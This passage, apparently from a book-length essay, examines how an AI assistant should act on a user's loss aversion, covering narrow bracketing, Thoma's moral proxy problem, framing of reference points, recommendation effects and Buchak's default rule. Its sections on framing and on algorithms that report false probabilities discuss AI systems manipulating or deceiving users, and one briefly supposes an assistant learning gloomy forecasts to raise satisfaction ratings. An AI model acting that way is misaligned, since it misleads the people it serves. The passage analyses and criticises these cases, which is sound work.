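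If the AI fits the function to her large choices, it gives sensible advice about large risks but overrules her about small ones, as happened with the coin bet under the closest-fitting expected utility model.

One reply is to apply the utility function to gains and losses instead of total wealth. Schechter (2006), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory: A Calibration Exercise*, reports that James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj defended expected utility theory this way. They are right that the theorem no longer applies. But a function of gains and losses has a reference point, one of the features a correction based on expected utility theory was supposed to remove.

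Giving up expected utility theory may not be enough either. Safra and Segal (2008) show in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* that arguments similar to Rabin's apply to other general theories. Buchak's theory with linear utility avoids the problem for a bet considered alone, but it favours the coin bet once the woman's other risks are included, as the earlier example of uncertain savings showed. Refusals of small bets are easiest to explain if people judge each bet by itself, as though they faced no other risks.

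### What narrow bracketing costs

Narrow bracketing is judging each risky choice by itself instead of together with the others one faces. It can cost a person money for certain. Suppose Ana, whose λ of 2.25 reflects her values, makes two decisions on the same day:

- She can pay $16 or take the coin bet, which wins $150 or loses $100.
- She can receive $124 or toss another coin for $250 or nothing.

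If she judges each decision alone, she pays $16 to avoid the coin bet, because a sure loss of $16 counts as −36 and the bet as −37.5. She then takes the gamble for $250 over the $124, because the gamble is worth 125 to her. Together these choices leave her with an equal chance of $234 or −$16. If she had accepted the coin bet and taken the $124, she would have had an equal chance of $274 or $24, which is $40 more in each case with the same risk.

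The example follows a general recipe from Rabin and Weizsäcker's *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices* (2009). Adding a fixed sum to every outcome of a gamble can change how much a person would pay to avoid it. If she brackets narrowly, someone can then construct two independent choices in which she pays to avoid a risk in one and accepts the same risk in the other, where avoiding it would have cost less. People are safe from this only if their aversion to a given gamble stays the same whatever fixed sum is added to it. Rabin and Weizsäcker also prove that a slight tendency to bracket narrowly is enough to create such pairs.

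Their experiments used a problem that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981. Subjects chose between a sure gain of £2.40 and a 25% chance of winning £10, and between a sure loss of £7.50 and a 75% chance of losing £10. Both choices were on one sheet, and the instructions explained that the results would be added together. Taking the sure gain and gambling on the loss has the same odds as the opposite pair, but leaves a person £0.10 worse off in either outcome.

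With real money, 28% of 53 subjects, mostly students in London, chose the inferior pair. When Rabin and Weizsäcker showed another 45 people the four possible combinations with the amounts already added up, none of them chose it. In a survey of the American public with hypothetical amounts a hundred times as large, 66% chose the inferior pair when the decisions were separate and 6% when they were combined.

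Another problem in the survey involved loss aversion. People chose whether to accept an even chance of winning $600 or losing $500, and whether to lose $500 for certain or take an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. About half declined the favourable bet and gambled on the loss, which gave up $50 on average. Combining the amounts helped less here, since 29% still chose the inferior option. Rabin and Weizsäcker admit that they can't explain this. The result suggests that a clear display won't prevent every such mistake.

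Rabin and Weizsäcker estimate that people made about 89% of the decisions in the survey with narrow brackets, and they found no significant effect of education on the inferior choices. The 89% depends on the strong assumption that everyone shares the same underlying preferences. Respondents were not paid for their choices, and the study did not examine how often such pairs occur in daily life. The cost of choosing the inferior pair is much less open to dispute, because a person who prefers more money to less has no reason to want it, however she feels about losses.

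An assistant that applied Ana's λ to each request separately would make this mistake on her behalf, so it should combine the decisions she faces at the same time. It can do this without correcting her loss aversion. In the $40 example, applying λ = 2.25 to her total result leads to the better pair, because that total can't be a loss.

It is harder to say how far the assistant should extend the bracket. If Ana will receive a hundred offers like the coin bet over the next few years, accepting them all would earn her $2,500 on average, with a 1.8% chance of a net loss. She may want the assistant to accept them once she has seen those figures. But she might mind each $100 loss when it happens, even in a good year, and she would have about fifty of them. How often she learns her results could affect how much she minds, as it does for investors who check their portfolios. The assistant can ask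 whether she cares about each bet or about her total at the end of the year.

### One user or all of them

A developer whose assistant serves a million people settles far more risky choices than any one of those people will face. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022), Thoma argues that this leads to the "moral proxy problem", the question of whom an artificial agent is deciding for. It could act for the individual who would otherwise have made the choice, or for the designers and regulators who control the behavior of many such agents.

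Thoma's main example is an automated centre that can send a rescue team to only one of two accidents. At Accident 1, the team will certainly save one person. At Accident 2, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. Going to Accident 2 saves 1.5 lives on average, so a centre that maximises the expected number of lives saved always chooses it. Thoma thinks many human coordinators would choose Accident 1, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral.

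Now suppose a designer must set one rule for a hundred independent cases like this. Always choosing Accident 1 saves 100 people, while always choosing Accident 2 saves 150 on average and has less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. Thoma concludes that insisting on the safe option would now be unreasonably cautious.

The arithmetic is the same as in Samuelson's bet. Compared with Accident 1, going to Accident 2 saves either two more people or one fewer, with equal chances, just as his colleague could win $200 or lose $100. The chance of doing worse over a hundred cases is therefore also about 0.04%. But Samuelson's colleague held both attitudes himself, whereas here the coordinator and the designer are different people facing different choices. Thoma points out that neither has to be inconsistent.

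Designers usually build artificial agents to maximise the average value of some objective, so in Thoma's view they have tacitly adopted the designer's perspective on risk. An agent that acted for its user would need to allow for the user's attitude to risk, perhaps through a setting the user could change. Thoma defends this partly on grounds of neutrality. Reasonable people disagree about how much risk to take, and letting each of them decide avoids imposing one answer on everyone. It may also be unfair to hold users responsible for risky choices that make sense only to someone who controls thousands of such choices.

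The designer has a case too. Thoma notes that before machines took over such choices, often nobody faced all of them at once, but the designer now does. A designer who copies the caution of individual coordinators knows that more people will almost certainly die as a result. Thoma doesn't choose between the two perspectives and thinks the answer may depend on the context. A risk-averse user can't be expected to welcome the designer's rule as cooperation, because it doesn't improve the odds of the choice made for her.

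### When adding up the risks fails

The designer's argument requires many cases, and more of them when the risky option is only slightly better on average. Thoma also describes a version in which the chance of saving three people at Accident 2 is only 34%, so going there saves 1.02 people on average. Over a hundred cases, always going to Accident 2 would then have about a 46% chance of saving fewer people than always going to Accident 1. Reducing that chance to 0.5% would take more than 30,000 cases. Risk neutrality favours Accident 2 however many cases there are, but a rescue service with a few dozen cases a year could not be nearly certain of saving more people by always going there.

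The cases also may not be independent, although Thoma assumes they are. Suppose a player wins each of Samuelson's tosses with probability 0.7 in a good year and 0.3 in a bad year, and good and bad years are equally likely. The chance of winning a single toss is still 1/2. But over a hundred tosses in one year, the chance of a net loss is about 39%, compared with 0.04% if the tosses are independent. With more tosses, the chance of a net loss rises towards 50%, because in a bad year the player loses an average of $10 per toss. Many investments are similar because they tend to fall together.

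Copies of one AI system can also all make the same mistake. If an assistant believes the coin bet wins half the time but the true chance is 35%, each bet loses $12.50 on average. One cautious user would lose little from that error, but a developer who told every copy to accept the bet would make an overall loss almost certain. Thoma's argument is about agents that know the probabilities precisely, so it doesn't support risk neutrality when the probabilities are estimates that could be wrong.

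Losses can also end the sequence. The 0.04% chance of a loss assumes that the player can keep paying until the hundredth toss. If the woman has only $300 to bet and must stop when it is gone, she has almost a 24% chance of losing it all. With $1,000 the chance is about 0.8%. Samuelson gave the extreme case of a person living at bare subsistence, who might reject any sequence that could involve a loss, however long. *In this particular battle between physicists and economists* (2020), a post on a statistics blog, recommends a favourable $100 bet on the assumption that the $100 is not the person's last.

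Repeating a bet can make matters worse when the stakes grow with her savings. Suppose she repeatedly bets everything she has on a fair coin toss that adds 50% or takes away 40%. Her wealth grows by 5% a toss on average, but one win and one loss together leave her with 1.5 × 0.6 = 90% of what she had. If she starts with $10,000, the median result after a hundred tosses is about $52, and she has an 86% chance of ending up poorer than she began. The average is high because a few unlikely outcomes bring enormous winnings.

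Some theorists conclude that an investor should maximise the long-run rate of growth, which would rule out this gamble. Ross (1999), discussing Samuelson's fallacy, objects that this is equivalent to maximising the expected logarithm of wealth, and that its advocates are in effect calling every other utility function irrational. An assistant that applied the growth rule to everyone would impose an attitude to risk, as a risk-neutral assistant does.

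Other choices won't recur. Someone sells her only house once and decides once whether to leave a secure job to start a business. She will face other risks, which give her a reason not to panic about a small one, but they may be far too small to make up for a bad result on the house or the business. An AI could tell her that people who take such chances do well on average, but she will not share in the other people's gains.

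The same is true of a developer's total. If a million women each take the coin bet with a separate coin, together they gain about $25 million and have practically no chance of losing money as a group. Yet about half a million of them lose $100 each. The bet is still worth −37.5 to Ana, and other people's winnings don't compensate her. A rescue service can add up its results because its purpose is to save lives, no matter whose, whereas a personal assistant handles one woman's money.

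Users could make the total relevant by agreeing to share it. If a hundred of them took the bet with separate coins and split the proceeds equally, each would receive $25 on average and have a 1.8% chance of losing anything. This is what Samuelson meant by dividing a risk among more owners, and it would give Ana a good reason to accept. Sharing requires her consent, and it wouldn't reduce her risk if everyone bet on the same coin.

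Adding up lives raises a further problem when the risks fall on different people. In another of Thoma's examples, a self-driving car whose own passenger is safe either way can stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing a pedestrian, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car. Over 100,000 such cases, staying in lane kills 300 people on average. Changing lanes kills 200 on average, with only about a 0.7% chance of killing more than 250. Changing lanes therefore does better in total, but it moves the danger from pedestrians to people in other cars, who may object that they were not consulted. Thoma deliberately sets aside whether the risk is distributed fairly, and expected utility theory seems unable to distinguish between harming a particular one of two people for certain and tossing a fair coin to decide which of them is harmed.

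## How an assistant's framing sets the reference point

An assistant that respects a person's loss aversion still has to decide what counts as a loss. This was easy in the coin bet, because Ana compared both results with the money she already had. Other choices have several plausible starting points, and an assistant can suggest one of them just by how it describes the options.

### One share and three reference points

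Suppose Ana, whose λ of 2.25 reflects her values, bought a share at $80. The price rose to $120 and has since fallen to $100. She can sell the share today or hold it for another month, after which it will be worth $85 or $125 with equal probability, an average of $105. As before, her basic utility is linear and she doesn't weight probabilities.

| Reference point | Value of selling | Value of holding | Her choice |
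|---|---|---|---|
| $100 (today's price) | 0 | 0.5 × 25 − 0.5 × 2.25 × 15 = −4.4 | Sell |
| $80 (what she paid) | 20 | 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 45 = 25 | Hold |
| $120 (the peak) | −2.25 × 20 = −45 | 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 2.25 × 35 = −36.9 | Hold |

If she measures results from $80, every possible result is a gain, so only the average matters and she holds. If she measures from $120, selling makes a loss certain, while holding gives her an even chance of avoiding it, so she holds then too. She sells only if her reference point is between $93 and $107.

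Even if the assistant knew λ exactly, it therefore still wouldn't know what to do. It could truthfully tell Ana that her share is worth $100, that she has made $20, or that the share is $20 below its peak. If she adopts the reference point in the sentence she reads, she will sell after reading the first and hold after reading either of the others.

The description doesn't always change Ana's choice. If the better of the two future prices were above $133.75, she would hold whatever her reference point, and if it were below $115, she would sell. An assistant can check for these cases before considering how to frame the choice.

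### Expectations as the reference point

Most researchers have assumed that the reference point is the status quo, which here is today's price. Others have used a goal or an earlier status quo, such as the purchase price. If Ana's goal is to save for a $130 bicycle, selling leaves her $30 short, so she prefers to hold. Kőszegi and Rabin, in *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (2007), point out that these assumptions lead to inconsistent predictions. Measuring from the present explains why people refuse bets like the coin toss, but it takes an earlier reference point to explain why some investors take bad risks to recover their losses.

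In *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences* (2006), the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed replacing these assumptions with a single rule, that people compare results with what they recently expected. An employee who expected a salary of $60,000 and gets $50,000 feels a loss, even though she is richer than before. The rule also fits the earlier experiment with coffee mugs, because people who have just received a mug probably expect to keep it. Merchants expect to sell their stock, so a sale doesn't feel like a loss to them.

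In this model, a person with wealth w and reference point r has the utility

u(w | r) = m(w) + μ(m(w) − m(r))

where m is the ordinary value of the money and μ is the feeling of gain or loss. Suppose m(w) = w, and μ counts each dollar of gain as 1 and each dollar of loss as κ. A dollar above the reference point then adds 2 in total, and a dollar below it subtracts 1 + κ. Ana's choices show a ratio of 2.25, so her κ is 3.5. If she was unsure what to expect, she compares the result with each possibility and averages the feelings.

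| What Ana expected to do | Value of selling | Value of holding | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell at $100 | 100 | 91.25 | Sell |
| Hold for $85 or $125 | 63.75 | 80 | Hold |

If Ana expected to hold, she had a possible $125 in mind, and selling for $100 now feels partly like losing $25. Both plans are self-fulfilling, because whichever one she expects to follow becomes the better choice. Kőszegi and Rabin call such a plan a personal equilibrium. They assume people choose the best of these plans, which for Ana is selling, since it is worth 100 to her and holding is worth 80. But to choose it, she has to compare the plans in advance. If an assistant has talked for weeks as though she would keep the share, she may come to expect that, and holding will then be her best choice even though she would have been better off planning to sell.

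An assistant's price forecasts can have a similar effect. Suppose it predicted a month ago that the share would be worth $105 today, and Ana counted on that. She now prefers to sell. If it had predicted $110, she would prefer to hold, though the share's prospects are the same in both cases.

In an example from Kőszegi and Rabin, someone has a 50% chance of having to pay $100 and can insure against it for $55. If the risk is a surprise, both options feel like losses, and she goes without insurance. If she had already expected to spend $55 on insurance, the premium no longer feels like a loss. Going without insurance now feels like an even chance of gaining $55 or losing $45, which most loss-averse people would refuse, so she buys the policy. An assistant that included the premium in her budget months earlier would therefore change her choice.

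Some people would benefit from committing themselves early. Someone like Ana but with a κ of 2.25 can't rely on herself to sell, because if she expects to sell, holding is worth 100.6 to her when the day comes, slightly more than the 100 from selling. She will therefore expect to hold, and that plan is worth only 92.5. If she could give her assistant, a month ahead, a binding order to sell, she would get the full 100, and the assistant would be helping her carry out her own plan.

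A seller can exploit the same mechanism. If a pair of shoes is worth $100 to Ana, the model implies that she would pay up to $225 if she had expected to buy them at that price, but no more than about $44 if she had expected not to buy them. Kőszegi and Rabin mention car dealers who promise a very low price and raise it once the customer expects to own the car. A shopping assistant that referred to "your new shoes" before Ana had decided could influence her in a similar way, whether or not anyone had designed it to.

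The model also implies that a person is happier with any given result if she expected less. An assistant trained to get high satisfaction ratings could therefore learn to make gloomy forecasts. But the forecasts themselves would hurt. In *Reference-Dependent Consumption Plans* (2009), Kőszegi and Rabin treat changes in beliefs about the future as gains and losses, and assume that bad news hurts more than good news pleases. If Ana felt such news at full strength, a false warning that lowered her expectations by $15 would reduce her happiness by 15 × 3.5 = 52.5, and learning the truth would restore only 15. She would also make worse plans in the meantime.

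It is uncertain how far expectations determine the reference point. Kőszegi and Rabin call their assumption extreme and say that research on the question is limited. Some support comes from the game show "Deal or No Deal", in which contestants turned down better offers after several rounds of bad news, as if they were still comparing the offers with what they had hoped to win. *Status Quo Bias and the Decoy Effect* (2020) reports that changing the status quo reversed people's attitudes to risk, which Kőszegi and Rabin's model can accommodate. *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Utility* (2026) calls their model the most prominent account of where reference points come from, but proposes a rival in which the reference point follows from a person's preferences and expectations need not be self-fulfilling. An assistant that knows Ana's plans should therefore not assume that it knows her reference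 point, because her expectation is only one candidate.

### The disease problem

In the best-known demonstration of framing, Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked people to imagine a disease expected to kill 600. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and one with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. About 72% chose to save 200 for certain. A second group chose between the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that 600 would. In this group, 78% chose the gamble.

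The usual explanation for this reversal is that each further life saved or lost matters a little less than the one before. With the median exponent of 0.88, and leaving out probability weighting, saving 200 people is worth 106 and the gamble 93. In the second version, 400 deaths count as 195 and the gamble as 186, so the gamble is less bad. Loss aversion doesn't explain the reversal, because every result is a gain in the first version and a loss in the second, so λ multiplies both options equally or neither of them. As with sums of money, prospect-theory debiasing can leave this reversal in place.

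Other researchers have repeated the problem many times and usually found the same reversal, though often a weaker one. Part of the reversal may come from ambiguous wording. "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, and a reader might reasonably think some of them could survive too. An assistant can avoid this by stating both numbers.

Tversky and Kahneman argued that a rational person's preference should not reverse when the frame changes, and compared changing the frame to looking at an object from a different place, which changes its apparent size. The comparison fits the disease problem well, because the same people live or die under both descriptions. It fits Ana's share less well, because she may have a reason to care about getting back the $80 she paid that doesn't depend on how the assistant describes her options. For example, she may have borrowed the money.

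### When the recommendation becomes the reference point

An assistant may influence people most when it recommends something. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a person who treats the recommended action as the default and compares any other choice with it. If she departs from the recommendation and is wrong, the mistake feels worse than it would have without advice.

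Let c₁ be the cost of playing safe when the risk would have paid off, and c₂ the cost of taking the risk when it goes badly. Without any recommendation, she should take the risk if the chance of a bad result is no more than

c₁ / (c₁ + c₂)

McLaughlin and Spiess show that loss aversion relative to the recommended action multiplies the cost of a mistake by λ when she makes it against advice. The limit becomes

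c₁ / (c₁ + λc₂) if the assistant recommends the safe option

λc₁ / (λc₁ + c₂) if the assistant recommends the risky option

For the coin bet, c₁ is the $150 that Ana misses by refusing a winning toss, and c₂ is the $100 she can lose. With λ = 2.25, if the assistant recommends refusing, she accepts only if the chance of losing is at most 40%. If it recommends accepting, she accepts if that chance is at most about 77%. The coin is fair, so the chance is 50%, and she does whatever the assistant recommends. Her choice is therefore not evidence of what she wanted independently of the assistant's advice.

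Following advice this closely is a problem because the person often knows things the assistant doesn't, such as that she needs the $100 for rent on Friday. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that people follow recommendations more often as this kind of loss aversion grows, and that in some settings any recommendation leads to worse decisions than no recommendation.

One example shows how large the effect might be. The assistant and the user each see a random number between 0 and 1, and the risk goes badly if the two numbers add up to 1 or more. Both kinds of mistake are equally bad. A user acting alone makes a mistake 25% of the time. If the assistant recommends caution whenever its own number is above one half, a user who treats the recommendation only as information makes a mistake 12.5% of the time. With λ = 2.25, she makes one about 14.3% of the time, so the advice still helps her, but she doesn't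 make full use of her own number.

McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that the assistant should sometimes decline to recommend anything. If it does so when its number is in the middle third, the loss-averse user's mistakes fall to about 9%, because she has no recommendation to depart from and relies on her own number. They also show that an assistant should recommend less often if people are especially reluctant to go against its recommendations. When a user would read a risk score as a recommendation, withholding scores near the borderline can help, although it also destroys information. An assistant that does this should tell its user, for the same reason that it should not hide the results of bets it declined.

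Their model treats the extra pain of going against advice as a distortion, and the designer ignores it when judging how well the user has done. That seems right if the pain comes only from the assistant having spoken first. This is less clear for a doctor who fears a lawsuit if she overrules an algorithm and the patient suffers, because the lawsuit would do her real harm.

The experiments that McLaughlin and Spiess review are consistent with the model but don't prove it. Banker and Khetani (2019) found that algorithmic advice could lead people to choose plainly inferior options. In other studies, people followed an algorithm more closely when they saw its advice before forming a view than when they gave a provisional answer first. Deference could explain these results just as well as loss aversion. Whichever explanation is right, an assistant can take the simple precaution of asking Ana what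 she is inclined to do before it recommends anything.

### Reporting a false number to get the right choice

A more drastic approach is to change the information to offset the person's biases. *Decision-aid or Controller?* (Xu and Dean, 2023) studies algorithms that choose what to report based on how the user will react. In one example, a loan applicant has an 80% chance of repaying, but the manager underweights high probabilities and would treat an 80% chance as 67%. The algorithm therefore reports 94%, which leads the manager to act as if the chance were 80%.

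This manager responds to the square root of the odds he hears. He would treat the true odds of 4 to 1 as 2 to 1, so the algorithm reports 16 to 1, which he treats as 4 to 1. Xu and Dean show that an algorithm can often learn a person's weighting from past decisions, even if it has only given truthful estimates. An assistant with a record of Ana's choices might therefore be able to learn her weighting and adjust its reports in the same way.

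The distortion becomes extreme when the chances are small. Someone with the manager's weighting treats a 1% chance of winning a prize as if it were about 9%. To make her act as if it were 1%, the assistant would have to tell her that the chance was about 1 in 9,800. She knew the true chance and gave it extra weight, but she would now have a false belief, which she might repeat to someone else or use to compare lotteries. If Buchak is right that some probability weighting is rational, her weighting may not have been a mistake.

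The method also depends on the person not noticing. Xu and Dean analyse a user who knows what the algorithm is doing and wants a different decision from the one it is designed to produce. He discounts its reports, and in equilibrium he can learn from them only that the true value lies within some range. He learns less as the gap between the two decisions grows, until the report is useless. An assistant that adjusted its numbers for Ana's own good could therefore become unable to give her precise information.

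Xu and Dean worry about what they call "accountability laundering", in which a human appears to make the decision and takes the blame while the algorithm's designer controls the result. If Ana bought insurance because her assistant had exaggerated a risk, she would think she had chosen it. If the assistant overruled her openly, she could at least object. When the assistant thinks she is misjudging a probability, it can truthfully restate the chance as a frequency or tell her the average payoff.

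### Choosing a frame that the user can accept

Developers could argue that some influence is unavoidable, because an assistant can't describe Ana's share without mentioning some price. Doctors face the same difficulty in choosing between survival and mortality figures, and the German letters about retirement gave people a reference point whether or not anyone intended it. But even if no description is neutral, it doesn't follow that all are equally acceptable. An assistant that must put some number first can still choose it without trying to make Ana hold her share.

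The law bans only the worst cases. The European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems from using subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour, intentionally or not, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban, which has applied since February 2025, covers only cases where a person makes a decision she would not otherwise have made and this causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Telling Ana that her share is below its peak would probably be legal, even if it changed her choice. Giving a false probability is deceptive, but a developer could argue that it prevented harm. An assistant therefore needs a stricter standard than the law.

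The assistant could show Ana several frames together, telling her that she paid $80, that the price peaked at $120, and that it is $100 now. This is more honest than picking one frame, but it still isn't neutral. If she gave the three reference points equal weight, selling would be worth −8.3 and holding −5.4, so she would hold. If the assistant showed her only prices from the past week, all close to $100, she would sell. Showing several frames mainly helps Ana see that her answer depends on which comparison she makes, so she can then say which one matters to her.

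The assistant could instead use the user's frame. If Ana says she is $20 down from the peak, the assistant could accept $120 as her reference point. This respects how she sees the situation, but she may have got that number from a chart in her brokerage app, or from the assistant's own message last week. A company that controlled both the app and the assistant could choose her reference point and then claim to be following it.

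The assistant should probably use the frame she would endorse after seeing the alternatives. It can ask her before a particular sale is at stake, when she has less reason to pick an answer that justifies what she already wants to do. It might ask whether a fall from a temporary peak should count as a loss, or only a fall below what she paid or what she needs for retirement. It should then use the same reference point for every investment until she changes it. If it measured from the purchase price when that favoured holding and from today's price when that favoured selling, it would make her decisions for her while appearing to respect her loss aversion.

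Ana may have no answer, and some people would give a different one every time, so the assistant needs a default. Her total wealth today is a reasonable one because she can check it and nobody can easily manipulate it. The assistant should tell her that it is using this default and that measuring from the purchase price would lead to a different choice. It should also keep forecasts separate from encouragement and give her a range of prices with honest probabilities, because next month she may count any price below what it told her to expect as a loss.

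## Acting for someone whose attitudes are uncertain

Suppose a friend offers the coin bet to Cora, a new user. Her assistant knows nothing about her yet, including how she weighs losses against gains. It has a long record of Ana's and Bea's choices and knows that λ is 2.25 for both, but it may not know which of them regards her loss aversion as part of her values. A person's choices can reveal her attitude to risk but not whether she regards it as part of her values, so the assistant needs a separate way of handling each uncertainty.

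### A proxy or a tool

Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, compare two designs for AI systems that make risky decisions for people. A proxy copies its user's risk attitude as closely as it can. A tool has a risk attitude set by its developer, and the user chooses from a short menu of tools, much as savers choose a conservative, moderate or aggressive portfolio. Many designs fall between these. For example, a developer could build a system that copies the user's attitude unless it is reckless, or one that starts everyone at a default and allows small adjustments.

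How closely an assistant should follow its user's attitude to risk depends partly on its job. When an assistant sends emails and arranges meetings in the user's name, other people will treat its choices as hers, so it should take risks roughly as she would. This reason doesn't apply to a travel agent, who doesn't speak for the customer in this way.

Clatterbuck and colleagues also link the choice of design to why people care about risk. They imagine an adviser who stakes a cautious client's retirement savings on an extremely risky bet that happens to pay off. They argue that if the client cares about risk only as a means to money, she has lost nothing she values, which favours a tool. If she cares about the risk itself, the adviser has deprived her of something, which favours a proxy.

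The argument for a tool seems hasty. The client's good luck doesn't show that the adviser chose well for her. On Buchak's theory, the adviser still overrode a rational choice about how to pursue her goals. Clatterbuck and colleagues acknowledge in a note that interfering with someone's plans without her consent may be objectionable whatever her attitude to risk.

Thoma's *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) sets out three possible rules for people who choose for someone else: they may use any rational risk attitude, they must use one particular attitude, or they must defer to the other person's. A proxy follows the third rule, while either of the first two could justify a tool. Even supporters of deference will want some limits, such as not letting a self-driving car copy an owner who likes to drive 30 miles an hour over the speed limit.

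### Measuring an unknown risk attitude

A proxy can copy a person's risk attitudes only if it can measure them. Economists often measure them with a list of lotteries, such as the one Charles Holt and Susan Laury published in 2002. Each of its ten rows offers a safer lottery that pays $2.00 or $1.60 and a riskier one that pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the better prize rises from 10% in the first row to 100% in the last. A person who cares only about the average payoff takes the safer lottery in the first four rows and the riskier one in the rest. Between 56% and 81% of subjects, depending on the conditions, were more cautious than that.

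Clatterbuck and colleagues advise developers against relying on such lists. An assistant would normally ask about imaginary money, and people are more cautious when the money is real. In Holt and Laury's experiment, raising the stakes made subjects more cautious only if they would actually be paid. The results also depend too much on the method. People are more risk averse when they sell lotteries than when they buy them, and Holt and Laury's 2014 review found that the same people ranked differently in risk aversion under different methods. An assistant that classed Cora as cautious might have classed her as bold if it had used a different test.

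General self-reports have worked better. Thomas Dohmen and colleagues surveyed about 22,000 Germans and found that asking people how willing they were to take risks gave a fairly reliable estimate of their general attitude. Facts such as smoking and traffic offences were also informative, and the survey measures predicted behaviour in experiments with real payments. Reports of particular past decisions are less trustworthy, because people forget the details and remember unusual or unpleasant episodes best.

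An assistant with access to Cora's trading account could also study her past trades, which are real choices of the kind it will make for her. But the account won't show which other investments she considered, so the assistant may conclude that she preferred one investment to another when she never compared them.

Clatterbuck and colleagues use this evidence to propose a scheme closer to a tool than to a proxy. The user rates her willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, and the assistant puts her in one of five classes. For an international flight, it would get someone who answered 0 or 1 to the airport six hours early, someone in the middle class three hours early, and someone who answered 9 or 10 one hour early. It adjusts to her behaviour in each area of life separately, so what it learns from her flights doesn't affect how it handles her investments. In Dohmen's survey, risk attitudes in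 different areas had correlations of about 0.5, and a single common factor explained about 60% of the variation. A general score is therefore a useful start but leaves a lot unexplained.

Clatterbuck and colleagues predict that preset classes may work better than learning alone, based on earlier research rather than an experiment comparing the two designs. The evidence against lottery questions seems stronger than the evidence for five classes. A low score on lottery questions could come from loss aversion, a cautious risk function or having very little money, and these causes can require different choices.

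The score helps even less in deciding whether an attitude is a value. Bea might call herself cautious simply because she has noticed how often she refuses bets.

Clatterbuck and colleagues also suggest that, after a bad result, the assistant should tell the user how likely that result was and ask whether she still wants it to take such risks. Her answer would be more informative than a rating of the result. The assistant should also ask this question after some good results, because a user who has just lost money may be reporting her regret rather than her attitude to risk.

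### Buchak's rule for choosing for others

Until Cora answers any questions, the assistant needs a default assumption about her attitude to risk. Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, proposes that when choosing for someone else, one should use that person's own risk attitude if it is known, and otherwise assume the most risk-averse attitude that is reasonable.

"Reasonable" is narrower here than "rational". Buchak describes a person who never drives because she might have an accident, and so misses many good things. Her preferences are consistent, so she is rational in the decision-theoretic sense, but she gives the worst case far too much weight. Under the rule, we should ignore attitudes like hers.

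One of Buchak's examples shows how much can depend on the default. A person with a dull, stable job, worth 4 to her, could join a start-up. The start-up has a 20% chance of failing, which would be worth 1, a 50% chance of moderate success (4), a 29% chance of great success (6) and a 1% chance of amazing success (7). On average it is worth 4.01. With the risk function r(p) = p² it is worth

1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1 ≈ 3.10

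and with r(p) = √p, which favours risk, it is worth about 4.88. An assistant that had to answer the offer for someone it knew nothing about would keep her in her present job, provided that r(p) = p² is within reason.

Buchak supports the rule with an example about a driver whose back seatbelts are broken. The driver needs the passengers' permission to take them in that car, but doesn't need permission to repair the belts first and arrive late, even if it turns out that they would all have preferred to ride without seatbelts. Clatterbuck and colleagues observe that the example appeals to ordinary moral judgement and doesn't explain why caution should have this special status.

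They object that the rule counts the harm of exposing someone to a loss but neglects the harm of depriving her of a gain. An overly cautious adviser makes a client less likely to lose her savings but also less likely to have a comfortable retirement, and she can reasonably complain about that. Treating the possible loss as more important is already risk averse. The objection has force, but a neutral default has a similar problem, because treating both mistakes as equally serious assumes risk neutrality.

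The limit of reasonable caution is also vague, and Buchak admits that nobody can draw it precisely. With linear utility, the coin bet is worth −100 + 250r(1/2), so it is worth accepting only if r(1/2) is above 0.4. If the most cautious reasonable person has r(1/2) = 0.45, the assistant should risk $100 on a coin toss for any prize above about $122. If that person has r(1/2) = 0.25, the prize must exceed $300. Someone still has to choose between such limits for an assistant that follows the rule.

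Another difficulty is that the rule applies until the assistant knows the person's attitude, which it usually learns gradually. Suppose the assistant is 90% sure that Cora is risk neutral and assigns a 10% chance to r(p) = p². Read strictly, the rule still requires it to decline the coin bet. Most people would probably want an assistant to give such strong evidence more weight.

Buchak extends the rule to groups, arguing that anyone choosing for a group should adopt the attitude of its most risk-averse reasonable member. If a developer with a million users did this, a few very cautious people could set the default for everyone, including the many who are loss tolerant. Buchak's larger aim is to show that a society should give more weight to the interests of its worse-off members. Nebel, in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, objects that when outcomes are uncertain,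 this approach can recommend choices that every rational individual would reject. A cautious default could have the same defect if none of the users it applied to wanted it.

The rule does less damage if the assistant applies it to many risks together. With r(p) = p², a hundred coin bets are worth about +1,800. So the assistant should refuse a single bet for Cora but accept a long series if she can afford the losses along the way.

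### How people choose for others

Polman (2012), in *Self–Other Decision Making and Loss Aversion*, reported experiments in which people were less loss averse when choosing for others than when choosing for themselves. Caution towards others may therefore be less deeply rooted than the seatbelt example suggests.

In *Deciding for Others Reduces Loss Aversion*, Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016) compared the risks people take for themselves and for others, using real payments and subjects drawn at random from the Danish population. When nobody could lose money, subjects made the same choices for others as for themselves. When losses were possible, they took more risk for others. Andersson and colleagues suggest that loss aversion comes from emotions that are weaker when the money belongs to someone else.

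If they are right, this is some evidence that loss aversion is an error, since a calmer person who wished Bea well would accept the coin bet for her. But people may also mind another person's loss less because they won't bear it. Ana does bear it, and a friend's willingness to risk her $100 doesn't show that she is wrong to mind losing it. The experiments also don't refute Buchak's rule, because they record what people do, which may differ from what those people think they ought to do. But they give a developer reason to hesitate before using human advisers' choices as the standard for an assistant, because an assistant trained on choices people made for others could treat losses more lightly than its users would.

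### Whether loss aversion counts as a value

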